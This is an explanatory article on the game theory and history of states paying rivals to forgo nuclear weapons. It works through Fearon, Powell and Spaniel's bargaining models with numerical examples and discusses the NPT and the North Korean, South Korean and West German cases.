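# Buying off a rival's weapons program through concessions

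## Why a state might pay a rival not to arm

A state can buy off a rival's weapons program by offering concessions, such as money, technology, territory, relief from sanctions or a promise of protection, in return for the rival not building the weapon. The stronger state in such a bargain is the paying state, and the weaker one is the potential builder. Political scientists have worked out the theory of these bargains mainly for nuclear weapons, and most of the evidence also comes from the nuclear age. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) counts more than two dozen states that have at some time run a nuclear program with a military side, of which only ten acquired a bomb. The question of buying off a rival now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* has already applied the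 theory to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea made such a bargain. North Korea promised to freeze its nuclear program and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, which could supply plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to lead in arranging two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors to replace them. Light-water reactors are less useful for making bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. The day before the accord, Clinton (1994) promised in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* to use "the full powers of my office" to get the reactors financed and built.

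The deal looks odd from both sides. The United States was far stronger than North Korea, and it is not obvious why a strong country should pay a weak one for good behavior. North Korea was giving up what might have become its best protection against the United States in exchange for American promises. The Americans also had to trust that North Korea would not take the reactors and later go back to producing plutonium.

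### Bargaining when war is costly

The usual starting point is a theory of why wars happen. Both sides lose something in a war, whoever wins. If they could agree beforehand on the outcome the war would produce, they could have it without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) made their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. He illustrated it with two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

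In the general case, state A has probability p of winning a war against state B, and the two sides' costs of fighting are a and b, measured as fractions of the prize. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both do better under any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the two states' combined cost of fighting.

The range of possible settlements depends on each side's odds of winning a war. If A's chance of winning is 75 percent instead of 50, war is worth $55 to A and only $5 to B, so B can expect between $5 and $45 from a peaceful settlement. If B then acquires a weapon that makes the odds even, its range becomes $30 to $70. Even if it never fires the weapon, B can hold out for $25 more than before because its alternative to a settlement has improved. This change in the likely result of a war is called the power shift,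 and it partly explains why a strong state would pay a rival not to arm. A government that expects to concede more to a nuclear-armed rival later has a reason to offer something now to keep the rival unarmed.

Fearon's result assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, that the leaders do not seek out risk, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. The last assumption looks like the weakest, since a throne or a holy city is hard to divide. But states can compensate one side with money or other goods, and they have often done so. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. A payment for nuclear restraint is a similar kind of deal.

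If a better bargain than war always exists, something must keep states from reaching it. One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to hide them or bluff. If two players are both certain of victory, each will hold out for $80 of the $100, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but they could hardly prove these advantages to the Russians without spoiling the plan.

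### Why a promise may be worth nothing

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, however. The political scientist Robert Powell pointed out that, under the simple model, if both sides know the odds and the odds do not change, a state facing a dissatisfied rival should always prefer to concede, however large the concession has to be. Britain did not do this in 1939. According to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), British ministers grew less willing to satisfy Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted, and a few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

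Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, fits such cases better. In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer some bargain to war but cannot have it because both know that at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Courts can hold people to their contracts within a country, but no comparable authority can hold states to their agreements.

The standard example is preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In a numerical version of Powell's model, two evenly matched states share $100 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income and give the rest to the winner. Fighting now is worth $40 a year to each state (half a chance of $80). If one state's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent from next year on, it could then expect $64 a year from a war, so it will accept no less than that in peace, which leaves its rival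 at most $36. The rival does better to attack this year, while it can still expect $40 a year from war. Even if the rising state handed over the entire $100 for the current year, the extra $60 would only make up for fifteen years of receiving $36 instead of $40. The rising state could prevent the war by committing to keep taking less than $64 after it has become strong, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

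With these figures, war becomes a danger when the odds shift by more than 25 percentage points. A smaller shift leaves the declining state enough to make waiting worthwhile. In general, if both states care enough about the future, war follows when the shift in the odds times the fraction of the prize that survives a war exceeds the fraction that war destroys. This is why writers on the subject emphasize "large and rapid" shifts.

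Preventive war does not require either state to be aggressive or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may not fear invasion. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was hardly worth proposing because a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push harder there. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the First World War by itself.

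US officials have also considered war to stop rivals' nuclear programs. Debs and Monteiro recall that senior officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could get the bomb, and that others considered a strike on China's program less than two decades later. They also recall that Clinton came to the brink of war with North Korea in 1994, the year of the reactor deal. Paying for the reactors looks less strange when compared with fighting that war.

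Economic or population growth shifts the balance of power whether or not anyone intends it, but a government has to decide to build a nuclear weapon, and it can decide not to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments of this kind.

The preventive war story leaves out the possibility that a rising state could give up some of its future strength to calm its rival. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a state would not do this. A state that never builds the bomb does not need to promise that it will be moderate once it has one. States have bargained over the sources of their power by negotiating limits on missiles, creating demilitarized zones and pulling troops back from borders.

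The commitment problem remains, because the potential builder has to keep refraining every year and the other state has to keep making concessions to a country that remains unarmed. William Spaniel calls this exchange of continuing concessions for not building nuclear weapons a butter-for-bombs agreement. If such agreements are available, the spread of nuclear weapons becomes the same kind of puzzle as war. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a short summary of Spaniel's argument, therefore treats every new nuclear state as a bargaining failure that needs explaining.

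The choice of concession matters too, because some concessions strengthen the receiver. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands as leverage for further demands. The refusal led to the Winter War. Money or electricity is safer to give than a strategic island, though money can pay for soldiers and a power reactor also carries some military risk.

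### What a nuclear program involves

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually getting the explosive material, and enrichment is one of the two main ways to do it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and bombs generally use about 90 percent. Gas centrifuges raise the proportion step by step, and the early steps take the most work, so a plant that has produced reactor fuel has already done well over half of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

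The other route uses plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. A graphite-moderated reactor suits this purpose well and can run on natural uranium. A light-water reactor also makes plutonium, but its operators normally have to shut it down to remove fuel, which inspectors can notice. It also needs enriched fuel, which a country without centrifuges must buy abroad.

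The equipment for both routes also has civilian uses, so a country can come close to a bomb without deciding to build one. A country has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not. Japan, which enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, is the usual example. Latency gives a state something to bargain with, since no rival would make concessions to prevent a weapon that the state could never build. It also limits what concessions can achieve, because a government can shut a reactor or ship its uranium abroad, but its engineers still know how to start again.

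### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most states have already traded away the right to build nuclear weapons, on standard terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member pledges under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they also accept safeguards, the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that their nuclear work is peaceful.

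In return, Article IV acknowledges all members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages cooperation in developing it. Under Article VI, all parties, including the five with weapons, undertake to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Members also benefit from their neighbors' restraint, which is probably worth more to many of them than reactors. The preamble, in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, expresses the belief that the spread of these weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war.

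As an incentive for restraint, though, the treaty has obvious gaps. It offers the same terms to a country with no enemies as to one that expects an invasion. It doesn't promise to defend anyone or set a date for disarmament, and a member can leave on three months' notice. Members also disagree about whether the others are keeping their side. The review conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional issue. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over all three parts of the exchange: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. A state with a serious reason to want the bomb can therefore hold out for more than the treaty gives everyone. North Korea, for example,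 had been a member since 1985 when it was promised its two reactors.

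## How a deal can leave both sides better off

William Spaniel at first believed that butter-for-bombs agreements could not work. In 2009, before starting graduate school, he watched President Obama on television urging Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear program. As Spaniel recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the theories he knew suggested that such a deal would fail, because power drives concessions and a strong state has no reason to negotiate with a weak one. He set out to write a paper showing why power politics would doom the diplomacy, but when he worked through the mathematics, he found that he was wrong. He spent the next several years studying why any state builds nuclear weapons at all if such deals could work.

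Both sides of such a deal face a commitment problem. According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of Spaniel's model, it is surprising that a potential builder can credibly promise to honor the bargain, but not that some states are willing to offer concessions. The post suggests that observers missed that such promises can be credible because they focused too much on North Korea and too little on quieter cases such as South Korea and Australia.

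### The moves and the numbers

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of his book, models two states that bargain over the same prize in every period, without end. The balance of power shifts only if the potential builder decides to shift it and pays the cost. In a simple version of such a game, each period runs as follows:

1. The paying state offers the potential builder a share x of the prize and proposes to keep the rest.
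2. The potential builder accepts, goes to war, or takes the share and starts building.
3. If it starts building, the paying state sees this and can attack before the weapon is ready.
4. If the paying state does not attack, the builder has the weapon from the next period on, and the two states bargain under the new balance of power.

If one side accepts an offer, both face the same choices again in the next period. A war settles the dispute permanently, and each side receives its expected payoff from the war from then on.

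Six numbers describe the situation:

- p is the potential builder's chance of winning a war without the weapon.
- p′ is its chance of winning with the weapon.
- c_A is the paying state's cost of war in each period, as a fraction of the prize.
- c_B is the potential builder's cost of war in each period.
- k is the one-off cost of building the weapon, in units of one period's prize.
- d is the discount factor, the present value of one unit that arrives a period from now.

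For a hypothetical example, let p = 0.4, p′ = 0.6, c_A = 0.2, c_B = 0.1, k = 0.9 and d = 0.9. The weapon would raise the builder's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, and it costs nine-tenths of what the two states dispute in a single period. With a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 1 per period, starting now, has a present value of 10.

War is worth p − c_B = 0.3 per period to the unarmed builder and 1 − p − c_A = 0.4 to the paying state. If the builder had no nuclear option, the paying state could offer it 0.3 in every period and keep 0.7. The builder would accept, since fighting would bring it no more. (The paying state does this well because it makes the offers. A builder with more say in the bargaining could hold out for up to 0.6.)

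War is worth more to an armed builder, p′ − c_B = 0.5 per period, so the paying state has to offer 0.5. The two states still don't fight, because the paying state keeps 0.5 in peace and could expect only 0.2 from war. Bas and Coe prove the same result for their own model in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. Once the weapon exists, the other state offers just enough in every period to match what the builder could expect from war, and the builder accepts.

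### The price of restraint

To keep the builder from arming, the paying state can offer less than the full share the builder would get once armed. Arming would give the builder 0.5 per period, but it would have to spend 0.9 to build the weapon, so it would accept somewhat less than 0.5 per period instead.

The exact figure comes from comparing two plans. A builder that accepts a share x forever has a total of x/(1 − d). A builder that takes x for one period, spends k on the weapon and then receives the armed share has a total of

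x − k + d(p′ − c_B)/(1 − d).

The price of restraint is the share that makes the two totals equal. Subtracting x from both sides leaves dx/(1 − d) on the left, and solving for x gives

x* = p′ − c_B − k(1 − d)/d.

The first two terms are the armed share. The last term converts the cost of building into an equivalent deduction in every later period. In this example, the deduction is 0.9 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.1, so the smallest offer the builder will accept in exchange for not building is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it accepts that offer forever, its total is 4.0. If it builds, it gets 0.4 now, pays 0.9 for the weapon, and gets 4.5 from all later periods at the armed share, for a total that is also 4.0.

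The builder would have received 0.3 of the 0.4 without any nuclear option. The other state concedes the remaining 0.1 in exchange for restraint. That concession is for a weapon that does not exist, which is why the subtitle of Spaniel's chapter refers to potential power.

The builder's present strength, p, does not appear in the formula, so a country with poor prospects in a conventional war can get the same share as a stronger one if the bomb would leave both in the same position. The share does depend on how patient the builder is. A one-off cost matters little to a builder that cares a great deal about the future, so with d at 0.99 the share needed to buy it off rises to about 0.49, almost the whole armed share.

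The formula also depends on the order of the moves. If the paying state could withhold the current payment as soon as it saw construction start, the builder would lose a period's income by cheating, and the price would fall to 0.36. If the weapon took two periods to build instead of one, while payments continued, the price would be about 0.39. These changes are small, and the reasoning behind the price stays the same.

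### Where the gain comes from

The state making the concessions receives 0.6 in every period of the deal, for a total of 6.0, which is more than it would get from either alternative. If it offered nothing, it would keep the whole prize for one period while the rival builds and then live with an armed rival, for a total of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. If it went to war at once, its total would be 4.0.

The builder also does better under the deal, which gives it 4.0. Without an offer, it would build and end up with 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6.

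The paying state gains 0.5 and the builder gains 0.4, which together equal the weapon's cost of 0.9. Both gain because nobody spends that 0.9 on a weapon whose only use, in this model, is to change how they split the prize. This saving is the only possible source of a gain for both in the example, since the prize is the same size with or without the bomb and an armed peace would also avoid the destruction of a war. In Spaniel's account, the saving is the surplus that the states can divide, and it disappears if the builder starts building.

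How the surplus is divided depends on which side has more bargaining power. The conceding state would offer a share of up to 0.45, at which point its total falls to the 5.5 it could get by letting the rival build. Any steady share between 0.40 and 0.45 keeps the rival from building and leaves the conceding state no worse off. In a guest post for the same blog, Spaniel points out that the state making the offers can offer just 0.40 and keep the money that the rival saves.

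### What holds the deal together

Each state keeps to the deal without a court to enforce it, because it would lose by leaving. This answers the worry that either state will break its word, as long as what each stands to gain or lose stays the same.

Suppose the paying state goes back to offering 0.3. The builder would get a total of 3.0 by accepting that forever, but 0.3 − 0.9 + 4.5 = 3.9 by building, so it builds. The paying state then gets 0.7 in the period when it cuts the payment and 0.5 in every later one, for a total of 5.2, when it could have had 6.0. Stopping the concession entirely would bring it 5.5, still less than 6.0.

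The builder has no reason to cheat either. If it takes the 0.4 and starts building, it does no better than if it had honored the deal, and a slightly larger offer makes cheating worse. At 0.41, honoring the deal is worth 4.1 and cheating is worth 4.01. Spaniel notes that a large enough offer deters cheating even if the state making the offer cannot see whether its rival is building, although hidden programs cause other problems.

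A 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva describes a continual exchange in which, every period, the builder receives a concession and shows restraint in return. The post acknowledges that the state making the concessions would rather not live under the threat forever. That state accepts the deal because it would expect worse terms from a rival that already had the bomb.

A state can buy a machine with a single payment, but it can't secure a rival's restraint that way. Suppose the paying state offered the extra 0.1 per period as a lump sum, at its present value of 1.0, and then returned to offering 0.3. The builder would keep the money, face the choice between 3.0 and 3.9 again from the next period on, and build. A lump sum can compensate the builder for giving up its option to build, but it doesn't remove that option or the reason to use it.

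The deal also depends on the builder remaining able to build, because that threat keeps the payments coming. If the builder gave up this ability altogether, the paying state could cut the share to 0.3 without fear. A builder that foresees this will be reluctant to disarm so thoroughly, although the paying state's negotiators would usually like to see its facilities destroyed.

### When no payment is necessary

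Spaniel finds that concessions occur only in a middle range of cases, where building weapons does not cost too much and the builder does not fear an attack. Changing one number at a time in the example shows the limits of this range.

If the weapon costs 2.0 instead of 0.9, the formula gives a price of about 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 that the builder receives anyway. Building would leave it with 0.3 − 2.0 + 4.5 = 2.8, against 3.0 for accepting the ordinary share. The paying state knows that the builder would do worse by building, so it has no reason to offer extra concessions. With the other figures unchanged, this happens whenever the weapon's cost, k, is above 1.8.

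A much more powerful weapon also removes the need for extra concessions, but this time because the other state would attack to stop the rival from building it. Let p′ be 0.8, with k back at 0.9. Once armed, the rival would receive 0.7 per period and leave the other state only 0.3. If the other state offers the ordinary share of 0.3 and sees the rival start building, it can expect 0.7 + 2.7 = 3.4 from letting the program finish and 4.0 from attacking, so it will attack. The rival knows this, so it does not build and accepts 0.3 per period.

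In general, the threat of preventive war is credible against a builder that receives only the ordinary share when

d(p′ − p) > c_A + c_B.

The left side is the power shift, slightly discounted because it arrives a period later, and the right side is the combined losses from war. With these figures, the threat to attack becomes credible when the weapon would raise the chance of winning by more than about 33 percentage points. As in Powell's model, a large shift makes fighting attractive, but here the rising state can avoid the attack by not building the weapon, so the threat prevents war.

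A better weapon can be worth less to the country that might build it. The builder can extract a share of 0.4 at p′ = 0.6 and 0.5 at p′ = 0.7. At p′ = 0.8 the share falls to 0.3, because the paying state would now be willing to fight to stop the builder from getting the bomb. This drop depends on the paying state seeing the program in time.

In the remaining case, the weapon is cheap to build. If k is 0.3, the rival saves little by not building, so the concession needed to stop it rises to about 0.47. The other state would get a total of about 5.3 under the deal but 5.5 by offering nothing and letting the rival build, so it accepts a nuclear rival that it could have bought off.

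If the paying state refuses to pay, it keeps an extra 0.47 in the first period. If it pays, it keeps an extra 0.03 in every later period, because the rival takes 0.47 instead of 0.5, and those savings are worth only 0.3 today. Spaniel argues that a patient enough state prefers the deal to taking as much as it can up front and facing an armed rival afterward. In this version of the game, patience alone does not guarantee this, because a patient rival also asks for more. The paying state prefers the deal when k is at least d(p′ − c_B), which is 0.45 here.

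| Case | What happens | Paying state's total | Builder's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example (k = 0.9, p′ = 0.6) | Deal at a share of 0.40 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Costly weapon (k = 2.0) | No building, ordinary share of 0.30 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Powerful weapon (p′ = 0.8) | Threat of attack, ordinary share of 0.30 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Cheap weapon (k = 0.3) | No offer, the rival builds | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Slightly dearer weapon (k = 0.5) | Deal at a share of 0.44 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

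### Why a builder may want its bomb to cost more

The last two rows of the table show that a country considering nuclear weapons can be better off when they cost more. When the weapon costs 0.3, the paying state makes no offer, and the builder has to arm itself to get anything, which leaves it with 4.2. When the weapon costs 0.5, the paying state prefers to buy restraint, and the builder collects 4.4 without spending anything. The paying state also gains slightly.

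A higher cost helps the builder only by getting the other state to offer concessions instead of refusing. Once there is a deal, any further increase weakens the builder's bargaining position because carrying out its threat to build becomes less attractive. The builder's total falls back to 4.2 when the weapon costs about 0.7, and to 4.0 in the main example. The builder would therefore like the cost to be just high enough for the other side to start paying. Duck of Minerva similarly argues that the builder must find the cost bearable but unattractive.

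Spaniel's own illustration of this effect, in the guest post, assumes a different outcome if there is no deal. The state offering concessions cannot see whether its rival is building a bomb. When the bomb is cheap to build, this state would rather fight than make the large concessions needed to prevent it. The rival then sometimes arms, the other state sometimes attacks, and both waste resources. When the bomb costs more, smaller concessions are enough, and the state is willing to make them. At the exact cost where it becomes willing, the conceding state does no better than in a war, and the rival receives everything that the two have saved.

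In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a Stanford talk that preceded the book, Spaniel (2016) argued that raising the cost of building nuclear weapons often benefits both sides, including the state that might have built them. By this argument, export controls and inspections can help the states they restrict, though they are usually seen as burdens that the nuclear powers place on everyone else. The benefit depends on how far the cost rises. In the numerical example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 helps the builder, but raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 reduces the builder's total payoff by almost a third.

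### How much depends on the assumptions

In the baseline game, each state knows all six numbers. Real governments have to guess several of them, especially how hard it would be for the rival to build a bomb. Suppose the paying state thinks k, the rival's cost of building, might be either 0.9 or 0.5. An offer of 0.44 satisfies the rival in both cases and leaves the paying state with about 5.6. An offer of 0.40 satisfies the rival only if k is 0.9, which leaves the paying state with 6.0. If k is 0.5, the rival builds and the paying state is left with 5.1.

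The state offering concessions does better with the low offer if it puts the chance that the rival has the higher cost at slightly more than one half. It may therefore knowingly accept an almost even chance that the rival will build, even though a more generous offer would have prevented it. A government will take some risk of proliferation to avoid conceding more to a rival who would have settled for less. Spaniel gives this kind of uncertainty as one of his two main explanations for why states still acquire nuclear weapons.

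A government can also try to find out what a weapons program would cost its rival. In *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel 2022), members of the non-proliferation regime give technical help to countries that are considering nuclear weapons. The help shortens the time the recipient needs to build a bomb, but it also gives the donors information about how capable the recipient's nuclear establishment is, which lets them set their other concessions more accurately.

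The numbers in the example also stay fixed. In practice, the builder may lose its ability to build, or the paying state may become more willing to fight. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, shows that a deal can fail when an attack is not credible today but will be later, because the builder has to arm while it safely can.

Another simplification is that the builder shifts the balance once, with a single purchase. This suits nuclear weapons better than tanks or railways, which a state can keep adding for decades. In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel 2025), the rising state arms repeatedly and pays each time. War can then break out even if every step is small. The rising state could fight now and avoid all later spending on arms, so to keep the peace its rival has to compensate it for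 that spending in every round. If the rise lasts long enough, the rival would lose more by compensating it than by fighting.

Under the same conditions, however, the two states can also reach what the paper calls a grand bargain. The declining state makes one generous offer, repeats it in every period, and threatens war if the rival resumes arming. This is harsher than the nuclear deal in the main example, where the state making concessions never has to threaten an attack. The paper's historical example is the end of the Great Game, the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. The two empires settled their disputes there in a 1907 convention, after leading British politicians had seriously considered war. The convention held for about ten years, until the Russian Revolution, too short a time to show that such a bargain could last.

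The model also requires a prize that the states can divide finely. Fearon's answer, that money can make up the difference, applies here too, but the range of acceptable offers is narrow. In the main example, the paying state has to offer at least 0.40 and will not go above 0.45. If the only concession available were a naval base worth 0.2 to the builder on top of its ordinary share of 0.3, the total would be 0.5, and the paying state would prefer to let the builder go ahead. A base can't usefully be split, so the two states would have to find a smaller concession or arrange for the builder to give something back.

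Treating each state as a single person is probably the least realistic assumption. The government that agrees to pay may not control the legislature that has to supply the money, and a different party may hold office a few years later. CNAS (2019), a think tank in Washington, advised American presidents to consult Congress more closely on nonproliferation deals, because this lowers the chance that later sanctions will violate a deal already in force. The builder is divided too. A share of 0.4 may be good for the country as a whole but leave the scientists and officers who run the weapons program without jobs. If they have enough influence, the concessions have to satisfy them too, and could need to be well above what the formula gives.

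Finally, the example assumes that whatever the paying state gives up reaches the builder in full. In practice, corruption or delay can waste much of a concession, and the paying state's leaders may also suffer politically for rewarding an enemy. But the builder needs only an extra 0.1 per period, and the paying state still gains if it gives up less than 0.15 to deliver that, provided that the larger concessions it would later make to an armed rival involve no such waste. Some concessions are also worth more to the receiver than to the giver. If the paying state could supply the extra 0.1 by giving up only 0.05, its total from the deal would rise from 6.0 to 6.5.

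## What is offered: protection, technology, money and relief from sanctions

In the model, a concession is a share of the disputed prize. Real governments offer troops, reactors, cash or the end of an embargo, and these can affect a deal differently even when they are worth the same to the receiver. How much a government must concede, and how likely the deal is to last, depend on whether it can deliver the concession in instalments, whether it can withdraw it, whether the concession strengthens the receiver, and who bears the burden of providing it.

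### How the form of a concession changes the deal

Instalments matter because a builder keeps to the deal for the sake of payments it has yet to receive. In the main example, building is worth 0.9 more to the builder than accepting the ordinary share forever (3.9 against 3.0), so the extra payments still to come must always be worth at least 0.9. If the paying state pays in every period, the extra payments need a total present value of 1.0. If it instead makes one large extra payment every five periods, the builder could take one and start building at once, since the next is far off. Preventing this raises the required present value to about 1.52, which leaves the paying state with just under 5.5, slightly less than it would get by letting the rival build. A power station resembles one of these large payments because it produces nothing until it starts running.

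A state can offer a smaller concession if it can stop providing it as soon as it sees construction begin. In the main example, this reduces the concession needed from 0.40 to 0.36. Territory is the hardest concession to reverse, since the former owner may have to go to war to get it back.

Some concessions make the weapon easier to build. If the state making concessions shares know-how that halves the weapon's cost to 0.45, the concession needed to stop its rival from building the weapon rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which is the most the first state will concede.

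A third country can also make a deal possible by sharing the cost. When the weapon cost only 0.3, the paying state preferred an armed rival because the deal left it with 5.3 instead of 5.5. A third country that contributed a little under 0.02 per period would make up the difference.

| Concession | Can it come in instalments? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it strengthen the receiver? | Who bears the cost? |
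|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Yes, as long as the ally keeps it up | Yes, but slowly | Yes, against its enemies | The ally, in money and risk of war |
| Nuclear technology | Fuel and loans can, a reactor hardly | Fuel and loans yes, knowledge no | Often, by raising latency | The supplier, unless the receiver pays |
| Money | Yes | Future payments only | Yes, if it buys arms | The paying state or a third country |
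| Sanctions relief | Yes, one measure at a time | Yes, by reimposing sanctions | Yes, by restoring income | Often nobody, since trade resumes |
| Territory | Seldom | Usually only by force | Often | The former owner |

### How an ally's protection reduces the gain from building

A security guarantee gives a state some of the benefits it would seek from a bomb. Here an ally offers protection in exchange for restraint, and the opponent is a different country, whereas in the earlier example the opponent itself made the concessions.

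With the same numbers as before, suppose an ally's help raises the unarmed state's chance of winning a war against its enemy from 40 to 50 percent. The enemy then has to concede 0.4 per period instead of 0.3, and 0.4 is exactly enough to keep the state from arming. Part of what the state receives for not arming therefore comes out of the enemy's share, while the ally pays for the troops and accepts the risk of war.

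This result assumes that a bomb would replace the ally's help, so that an armed state would still win 60 percent of the time. If the ally would stay anyway and the armed state would win 70 percent of the time, building would be worth 0.4 − 0.9 + 5.4 = 4.9, against 4.0 for restraint. The state is safer than before, but it still gains 0.9 from building, as much as it did without an ally. A guarantee also fails if the state doubts it. If the state sees only an even chance that its ally would fight, its chance of winning unarmed is 45 percent, and it expects 3.5 from restraint and 3.95 from building.

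Doubts about allies are central to the theory in *Nuclear Politics*. Debs and Monteiro argue that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it is willing to build them and its enemies do not stop it first. They find no case of a state acquiring the bomb without seeing a serious threat, and no case of a weak state doing so without a powerful ally. An ally makes its partner less willing to build the bomb, but also protects the partner's nuclear program from attack.

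The numerical example can show this second effect too. When the weapon was very powerful (p′ = 0.8), the enemy's threat to attack kept the builder from arming. If an ally's presence raises the enemy's cost of war from 0.2 to 0.3, attacking is no longer worthwhile and the builder can arm.

A protected state is most likely to build a bomb when its ally deters an attack now but may not do so later, or when the state has aims that the ally does not share. In Debs and Monteiro's account, Pakistan built its bomb in the 1980s under moderate American protection that it did not expect to last. France wanted more independence from the United States than the alliance gave it.

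They conclude that threatening to abandon an ally works only if the ally is weak compared with its enemies, because it could not safely finish a bomb on its own. A stronger ally could, so its protector has to offer more protection or accept that the ally will build one.

A treaty alone may not be enough protection. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional forces stationed on or near their territory. Troops can help stop an invasion, and an attack that kills them makes it hard for the government that sent them to stay out of the war. A written assurance without troops, such as the one Ukraine received in 1994, is easier to ignore.

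### South Korea, 1970 to 1979

In 1970 South Korea had a defense treaty with the United States and hosted American nuclear weapons and about 61,000 American troops. That year President Nixon announced that one army division would leave, cutting the troops to about 40,000. President Park Chung-hee, who had sent some 50,000 soldiers to support the Americans in Vietnam, called the announcement a "profound shock."

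The treaty remained in force, and the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea did not change. Lanoszka recounts that Park's government nevertheless set up two agencies to study whether to build a bomb, and began a secret weapons program in 1972. By 1974, the government had signed a contract with a French company to design a reprocessing plant.

No document directly links the program to the troop cuts, so Lanoszka relies on timing and on how strongly Park's government protested. Park did not start a weapons program when North Korea tried to assassinate him in 1968, but only after American troops began to leave.

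The American embassy reported the program in December 1974. President Ford's administration threatened to block loans from the US Export-Import Bank for Kori 2, a planned nuclear power station. South Korea was short of energy and depended on the United States for reactors, uranium and credit. The administration also pressed foreign suppliers to pull out, and France eventually did. To reassure Park, Ford promised that the remaining American troops would stay, and the administration held back Pentagon plans to reorganize them. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

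It is less clear whether the Americans threatened to end the alliance. Some accounts say they did, but these rely on interviews given much later, and Lanoszka finds no document containing an explicit threat to end it. He puts more trust in a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, who had spoken to his American counterpart, Richard Sneider. According to the note, Sneider had orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

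President Carter then put this settlement at risk in May 1977 by ordering all US ground troops to leave South Korea by 1982. He also wanted Park to know that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but this threat had lost much of its force because he was already withdrawing the main part of the protection. A June 1978 CIA report found that officials in South Korea's nuclear research community wanted to keep the weapons option open. Carter eventually gave up the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists still broke safeguards rules with plutonium experiments in the early 1980s.

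Debs and Monteiro attribute South Korea's restraint to renewed American guarantees, while Lanoszka gives more weight to pressure on its economy and civilian nuclear industry. Ford used both at once, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. The program was also at an early stage, which probably made it easier to give up.

### Whether guarantees work through threats

Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* uses West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 to argue that reassurance may not be enough to stop a threatened state from seeking one. The state can never be certain that its ally will still protect it in twenty years, so it will want a bomb as insurance. To prevent this, the ally has to threaten to end its protection if the state builds a bomb and promise to continue it otherwise. Gerzhoy expects the threat to work when the state depends heavily on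 the ally's forces.

In *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's article, Miller (2016) writes that West Germany had perhaps the strongest guarantee the United States has ever given. Hundreds of thousands of American troops were in the country, and German units had physical access to American nuclear weapons. The West German government was still interested in its own bomb. Miller sees this as a problem for Debs and Monteiro, because West Germany's only serious security threat, the Soviet Union, also threatened the United States. They could reply that an ally can share a threat and still be unreliable, but West Germany's doubts despite such a strong guarantee fit Gerzhoy's theory better.

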